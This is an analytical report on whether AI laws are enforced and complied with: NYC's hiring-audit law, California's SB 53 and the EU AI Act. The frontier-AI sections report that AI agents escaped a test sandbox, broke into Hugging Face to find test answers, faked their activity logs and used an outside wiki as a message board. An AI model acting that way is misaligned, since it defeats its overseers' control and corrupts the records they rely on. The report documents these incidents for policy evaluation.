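New York City's Local Law 144 has also produced documents of doubtful value, but researchers and state auditors have examined them. The city council passed the law in late 2021, and after two delays the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. That gives the law a longer measured record than California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

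The law applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer can't use such a tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An independent auditor must conduct the audit, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that the tool will assess them, what it assesses, and that they may ask for another process, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The employer doesn't have to grant that request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

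Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $547,500, though the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting.

The law does not require a tool to pass its audit, so an employer whose audit reveals severe bias can keep using the tool as long as it posts the results.

### The impact ratio

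The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 35 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 35 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. Auditors also calculate the ratio for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

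Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit, and Local Law 144 doesn't mention it, but employers watch it closely.

For tools that give candidates a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), object that employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43, but the law requires only the first ratio.

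### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

The first systematic count took place about four months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned toward professional jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both.

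The count is probably a little low. Consumer Reports, which worked on the study, later emailed the employers, and the 26 replies revealed two audits that the searches had missed. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

There were only 18 audits from 391 employers, but an employer without one may not be breaking the law, because it may use no hiring tool or one that the law doesn't cover. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including human judgment. An employer that gives a software score 40 percent of the weight and splits the rest evenly between an interview and a written test needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but weights all three equally doesn't. Consumer Reports'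 *New Research* points out that if a hiring manager in practice pays most attention to the score, it's not clear how anyone would find out.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it. This differs from a low detection probability. A restaurant inspector can see whether the meat is cold, but someone who searches the right website for hours still can't see how an employer weighs its criteria.

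Eighteen employers posted audits, but the compliance rate depends on how many employers in the sample the law covers, which nobody knows. The rate is about 5 percent if the law covers all 391 employers, 30 percent if it covers 60, and 100 percent if it covers only the 18. Even the 18 is uncertain, because one of those employers posted its audit with a disclaimer saying that the law didn't cover its tool.

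Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. If those 26 were typical, the law would cover about 45 of the 391 employers, and about 40 percent of those 45 would have posted an audit. But that estimate relies on the employers' own claims about whether the law covers them, which is the point in dispute.

A rate near 100 percent is hard to believe, though. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the auditing business. Several audit firms said that clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

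In the last round of public comments, civil society groups asked the city to drop the phrase "substantially assist" from the definition of a covered tool, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups asked to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew about the drafting told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

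### Why a bad audit might stay in a drawer

About 96 percent of the impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, but people in the audit business said that, in their experience, many and perhaps most tools on the market fall below 0.8. One employer had posted an audit with low ratios for two groups but removed it before the students began searching, and it didn't reply to the researchers.

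An employer has a good reason to hide a bad result, because anyone who wants to sue could use it as evidence. In 2023 a tutoring company agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software rejected older applicants. (Local Law 144 audits don't test for age bias, but a claim about race or sex could cost as much.) Suppose an employer with a ratio of 0.7 thinks posting it would add a 2 percent chance of a settlement that size, which would cost $7,300 on average. If there is a 1 percent chance that the city would notice a missing audit and impose the full year's $547,500 in penalties, hiding the audit costs $5,475 on average, so the employer saves money by breaking the law. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 has much less to fear from lawsuits and may as well post.

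Employers with the worst audit results have the most to lose by obeying the law and posting them, which can badly distort the public record. Suppose 100 employers have audits, 60 with every ratio above 0.8 and 40 with at least one below. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second post their audits, the public sees 30 good audits and 4 bad ones. About 88 percent of the posted audits look fine, compared with 60 percent of all the audits.

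Posted audits also include unfavorable results. Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure counts audits, while the 96 percent figure counts ratios, so the two conflict less than they seem to. If 4 percent of ratios are low, an audit that reports 20 ratios has about a 56 percent chance of containing at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios may reflect small groups rather than biased tools. None of them came from comparing men with women overall.

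### What the posted audits leave out

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the audits leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they included.

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a published ratio of 0.90. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, so the ratio leaves them out. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32 percent, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 40 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be 1.21. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21.

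Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 percent. In the example, 20 of the 40 missing applicants would then be women, and if the tool had rejected all 20, the ratio would be 0.75. These worst cases don't show that the tools are biased, but they do show that a ratio above 0.8 is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks.

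Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too little of its own, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so such an audit would find no bias however the tool behaved. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers usually couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a firm acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results".

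A few violations are visible in the documents. The law requires employers to say when they first used the tool, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date in 86 percent of the audits. The law also requires a new audit every year, but they could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with a follow-up from 2024. The other 12 employers or vendors may have broken the rule, or they may have stopped using or selling the tool in New York, in which case they didn't need a new audit.

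### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement during the law's first two years and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper.

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's hotline, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the bias audits the law requires, so it gains when employers worry about enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

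Even a good hotline would have trouble detecting violations of this law, because applicants usually learn from the employer's required notice that software screened them. If an employer skips both the audit and the notice, nobody knows enough to complain, so the employers that violate the law most completely are the least likely to be caught.

The state auditors also repeated one of the city's reviews. The city had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The state found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. If all 17 were real, the city had caught at most about 6 percent of the violations. If a full investigation would have confirmed only eight, it had caught about 12 percent. The state may also have missed some violations, which would make the city's rate lower.

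Part of the reason seems to be that the city didn't use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult its technology office, though it could have done both.

The comparison still leaves out the most common suspected violation, failing to post an audit at all, because the 32 companies came from lists of posted audits that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published.

In its reply, the city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because it lacked resources. But most test calls did not reach the right place, so complaints would have been rare even if violations were common. The city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state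 had found.

### What the city has done since

Soon afterwards, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, reports that the agency has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was an early focus. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as emphasizing enforcement of existing laws.

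All of this probably makes employers think they are more likely to be caught, which may change some conduct even without a penalty, as investors' reaction to better-equipped European regulators suggests. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the state's audit among its three highlighted developments on AI in employment, which is weak evidence that the city had not won a prominent case by then. A settlement could easily have escaped notice. Many of the agency's other initiatives, on personalized pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions, compete for the same investigators.

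### Employers that stopped using the tools

Counting posted audits misses employers that respond to the law by not using automated tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools widely but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, in order to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes an employment lawyer, Michael Schulman, who had heard of others giving up tools they had been using. The city was bringing no cases at the time.

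Suppose 1,000 employers used covered tools before the law. Afterwards, 50 post audits, 300 drop the tools, 300 reduce the weight of the score until the law no longer applies, and 350 carry on as before. In total, 650 employers changed what they did, and 50 of the 400 that the law still covers, or 12.5 percent, comply. If the 300 reduced the weight only on paper, then 350 employers changed what they did and about 7 percent of the 700 covered employers comply, but the count of audits is still 50.

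Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told Columbia News Service that the law only "looks like we're regulating AI", since so few companies comply. The charge of paper compliance doesn't fit well, because most employers produced no documents and a few changed their conduct without producing any.

Whether dropping a tool helps applicants depends on what replaces it. If an employer replaces software that has an impact ratio of 0.85 with recruiters whose choices would score 0.70, the law has made hiring less fair. Nobody audits the recruiters, so their ratio is unknown. Schulman's clients worried about this because some of them had hoped the software would reach candidates whom alumni networks and word of mouth miss. Software can also be more biased than the people it replaces, and the reports of employers abandoning it don't indicate whether theirs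 was. These reports are few and secondhand, so they can't show how common the practice is.

### No figures from before the law

All the counts above come from after July 2023. Groves and colleagues found no data on how many employers had adopted such tools, let alone how many used them in ways the law covers. There is also no public record of how the tools treated different groups before the law, so evaluators have no baseline for comparison.

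Some conclusions don't depend on how employers behaved before the law. The city's review missed most of what the state's review found. The law has also not given job seekers the information it was meant to provide, since trained students often failed to find an audit or a notice after clicking through 17 or more pages. But calculating the compliance rate requires a denominator that only employers know, and nobody has estimated how much discrimination there would have been without the law. Wright and colleagues think the law may have done some good by forcing employers to measure their tools and ask whether they need them, but they can't say whether it has reduced discrimination.

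Even with more years of audits, a rise in the average posted ratio from 0.85 to 0.92 could mean either that the tools had become fairer or that more employers were withholding bad results. Gerchick and colleagues also found companies replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, so part of the record disappears each year.

A better comparison might use national employers. Federal rules require employers to keep anonymized demographic records of their hiring. An evaluator with access to these records could use difference-in-differences to compare the same firms' New York offices with their offices elsewhere, starting before the council passed the law in 2021. The effect would be hard to detect without knowing which employers had changed their tools. If the law raised the impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.90 at one employer in ten, the average would rise by only 0.01.

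The city could have collected that information from the start under a different law. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the agency before using a tool. With both changes, the city could compare a list of the tools in use with a list of the audits, and anyone could count the missing audits as violations.

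## Rules for frontier AI developers in California and the European Union

The laws on frontier AI developers cover a handful of well-known companies, so an evaluator knows whom to check, whereas New York's hiring law covers an unknown number of employers. Deciding what a particular accident or accusation shows is harder. The company may have broken a rule, or it may have complied because no rule covered what happened, however serious the event was. Outsiders may also know too little to tell which is true.

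All of these would count as violations if measured by accidents, but as compliance if measured by penalties. By early December 2026, no penalty had become public under California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and no agency or court had publicly found a company in breach of either.

### What the two laws require

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
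|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Makers of general-purpose models on the European market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 calculations) |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about compliance | Document the model and summarize its training data; for systemic risk, also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
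| Duties began | January 2026 | August 2025 |
| Enforcement began | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 was a compromise. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, left out both requirements.

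SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer chooses most of the safeguards itself and is then legally required to follow them. This resembles the whaling treaties, whose members set their own quotas. AEI defends SB 53's approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

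A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. According to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The public can't request these reports. The office will start publishing yearly anonymized totals in 2027, so outsiders would have learned nothing from the reports in 2026, even if every developer had complied.

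Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks, according to the office's page for submitting reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require developers to report critical safety incidents. Both laws define the term exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), so any gap in California's definition also exists in theirs.

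The Commission has stronger powers than California's attorney general. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, as well as for the underlying violation (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission normally orders a developer to change or withdraw a model only after a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

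### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a framework

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

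OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex had clarified the intent. Its tests had indicated that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its internal safety advisers had concluded the same.

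If the framework required the safeguards for high cybersecurity risk alone, OpenAI broke its framework, and with it the law, however little autonomy the model had. If the framework required them only when the model was also sufficiently autonomous, the accusation depends on how autonomous it was. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That counts against OpenAI's conclusion, though these benchmarks are also substitutes for a definitive measure.

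OpenAI's clarification is weak evidence of what the framework meant, because it came with the model rather than before it. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons, so OpenAI could have fixed the wording before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, made a similar point and said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. But he advocates stricter rules, and no neutral body has ruled on the wording.

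The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, no decision was public. The missing information is mostly legal in this case. Anyone can read the framework and the safety report, but nobody with authority has said which interpretation is binding or checked the autonomy tests.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to choose a plan, describe it honestly and keep to it. The case suggests that even this could be hard to enforce, because a developer that writes its own rule can word it loosely and use the loose wording as a defence.

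### The break-in that California's law did not cover

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it. The company had been testing the hacking skills of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents escaped the closed test environment and searched for the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

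At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four categories of critical safety incident, and only the last is open to much dispute.

| What happened | What else the definition requires | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No injuries |
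| A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below this |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | It does so outside a test designed to bring out this behavior, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

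Arnold and Llerena conclude that the incident arguably falls outside the fourth category. They think it arguably met the condition about testing, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking ability, not deception of OpenAI. They are less sure about deception, since public reporting in July didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The hardest condition to meet was higher catastrophic risk. An intrusion that hurt nobody and cost little falls far short of mass casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could make an accident worse.

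The evidence of deception grew stronger after Snow testified. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. But deception alone doesn't make an incident reportable, and the office's spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

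Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to establish that an incident shows higher catastrophic risk before it has to report the incident, even though the state wants reports so that it can judge the risk.

If the state's reading is right, OpenAI broke no rule by not reporting, so the incident isn't evidence that developers ignore SB 53. It does show how little the state would learn even if every developer complied. Suppose developers had 20 serious incidents in a year, 4 met the law's definition, and developers reported 3 of those. The compliance rate would be 75 percent, but the state would learn of only 15 percent of the incidents. Full compliance would raise that to 20 percent.

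The state's answer also settles only the reporting duty. SB 53 separately requires a developer's framework to address risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight, and requires the developer to follow it. The METR and Redwood investigators couldn't determine whether OpenAI ran the July test as its framework said it would. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the security failure. They could look at only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May.

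### What California did next

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark describes a lack of information and isn't evidence of violations. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, and state officials may pass reports of critical incidents to the legislature but don't have to. Even a committee chair might have known no more than the public about whether developers were sending in the reports and summaries.

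Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the break-in. Mission Local's account names no statute, so the investigation may not fall under SB 53, and other authorities have relied on older laws. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Altman on August 3 that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, among others. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to halt tests of this kind until it could show it ran them responsibly. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case meritless. If Bonta wins a penalty, an evaluator will need to check which law it was based on before crediting SB 53.

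Later in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to maintain stricter cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply, but might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs.

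OpenAI also said that it had paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had better security controls, and that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". If so, OpenAI changed its conduct substantially in a year when, according to the state, the reporting rule didn't apply, and no penalty is known. The break-in, the bad publicity and the prospect of new laws are more likely causes than SB 53 as it stood. Before-and-after figures for 2026 would still make the law look responsible for the improvement.

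In December Attorney General Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and set what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls "speed limits". Bonta was asking for more within 15 months of the 2025 compromise, which is some evidence against the worry that a weak law uses up the pressure for a strong one. But the break-in may be why he did, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said while running for Congress that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

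No SB 53 penalty had become public by early December. There probably hadn't been any, since the attorney general has to sue to collect one, which would normally leave a court record. The lack of public penalties is much weaker evidence that nobody was investigating.

### Europe's first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. Days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating the models had 36 people. Other EU bodies can help. By September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints from the public and for companies that build on other firms' models, which should make it more likely to hear of violations.

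The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a partner at a firm that represents AI providers in the EU. Accounts of who received the requests differ:

- Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, describes two sets. Some developers of the "most advanced" models, whom she didn't name, received questions about safety and security. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.
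- Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) says that dozens of companies received requests and connects them to the summer's incidents.
- Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, says that they went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. In September the Commission hadn't said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.
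- Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that both companies had received requests, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

There were probably at least two rounds of requests, a broad one in August and a narrower one aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic by October. That would fit both Virkkunen's remark to Euractiv that the August requests left out some providers with whom the Commission had been in close contact, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which dates the two companies' requests to October. But the Commission hasn't published a list of recipients, so an evaluator can't use the requests to separate companies that felt scrutiny in August from companies that didn't.

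The Commission's safety questions covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, it asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

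The copyright questions come closest to a clear violation. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained their models on, and Euractiv reports that many had published only sketchy information or none. Anyone can see when a summary is missing, but that isn't always a violation, because the Act gives models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. An evaluator would need each model's release date to count violations.

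Europe's reporting rule has also produced reports where California's didn't. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki based in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission told Reuters that the company had filed an incident report about it. Mission Local describes what appears to be the same episode and says SB 53 didn't cover it. Part of the reason is that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar minimum.

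Filing a report doesn't by itself mean OpenAI complied, however, because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it publicly, and the Commission's spokesperson wouldn't say when the report arrived. The record on the Hugging Face break-in is also unclear. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of it under the Act, but Brando Benifei, who steered the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

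### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face break-in and the incidents in which Anthropic's models entered three outside organizations all happened during tests. In October, lawyers and the Commission disagreed publicly about whether the exemption covers these incidents.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the developer putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Act doesn't govern the test itself but argued that it becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's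 summary of the report, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The law's wording supports Scannell's reading, and he says the drafters never foresaw escapes of this kind. The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, since a developer could otherwise do its riskiest work before release and owe Europe nothing for the damage. Stanciuc reports a different argument from people familiar with the Commission's thinking, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption may also fit OpenAI's unreleased model better than its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it already had duties for that model. The companies could also object that the Hugging Face break-in happened before the Commission's powers took effect, though the duties already applied.

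On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Even a successful case would leave much of the Act unchecked. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Thirty-six people can read many declarations, but confirming them means repeating the tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

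### Broken, not triggered or unknown

| Case | Finding in early December 2026 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex released without extra safeguards (SB 53) | Unknown | A ruling on what OpenAI's framework required |
| No report to California on Hugging Face (SB 53) | Not triggered, according to the state | A court reading the fourth category differently |
| OpenAI's precautions during that test (SB 53) | Unknown | OpenAI's internal records |
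| Missing summaries of training data (AI Act) | Probably broken by some developers | Release dates and a Commission decision |
| Break-ins during tests (AI Act) | Disputed whether triggered | A Commission decision, and probably a court's |
| Timing of OpenAI's report on the wiki (AI Act) | Unknown | The date the Commission received it |

Counting only confirmed violations in these six cases would give zero, and counting every accusation might give six. Neither number is a compliance rate, because the six cases aren't a random sample of developers' conduct.

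### Promises without a law

Developers have also made promises to governments that no statute enforces. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the publicly disclosed behavior of 16 companies against the eight commitments that leading AI companies made in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

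A zero on that scale means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that has excellent security but doesn't disclose it scores the same as a company with none, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences. So the 17 percent mostly reflects missing information, and reading it as a compliance rate could badly understate what companies do. SB 53 improves on this a little by requiring large developers to describe publicly how they protect their models. Somebody could later prove such a description false, but it doesn't show that the protection works.

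On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

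In January, it will be easy to check whether each company has hired an auditor. But hiring one will be weak evidence of safety, because the auditors will start work before the standards exist and each company will choose and pay its own, as plants in Gujarat did under the old system. A company that misses the deadline will have broken a promise but will not have violated SB 53 or the AI Act.

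## How the effect of frontier AI rules could be measured

An auditor can find out whether a developer kept a promise, but not whether a law caused it to. Finding that out requires estimating what the developer would have done without the law, and there is little evidence for such an estimate in frontier AI. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published a safety framework since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They replace their models every few months, and the disasters the laws aim to prevent are rare.

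### Eight firms and three quiet years

Suppose a lottery picks four of eight developers to be covered by a rule, and evaluators then count each firm's serious incidents. There are 70 ways to pick four firms out of eight, so if the rule did nothing, the covered firms would still have the four lowest counts in one pick out of 70, or 1.4 percent of the time. That is the smallest one-sided p-value the comparison can produce, even if the rule ended all incidents at the covered firms. With two covered firms out of five there are ten possible picks, so the smallest p-value is 10 percent, and the comparison can't meet the usual 5 percent standard however well the rule works.

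This limit also applied to Zhu's own study, which compared three framework revisions that developers had explained in prose with five explained in an itemised list. That gives 56 possible assignments, so the p-value could not have been lower than 1.8 percent. Readers of the prose accounts couldn't properly identify 70 percent of the important changes, compared with 61 percent for readers of the itemised ones. The p-value was 13 percent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

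These calculations also assume that the regulated firms are chosen at random, which is not true of any frontier AI law. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers with high revenue, and those developers differ from the rest in many other ways.

The effect of rules on catastrophes is even harder to measure, because an evaluator will probably have none to count. If each firm has a yearly chance r of causing one, the probability of seeing none in n firm-years is about e^(−rn). That probability falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on r is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eight firms with no catastrophe in three years give 24 firm-years and an upper bound of 12.5 percent per firm-year. At that rate, the eight firms together would average one catastrophe a year. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 300 firm-years without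 a catastrophe, or more than 37 years for eight firms.

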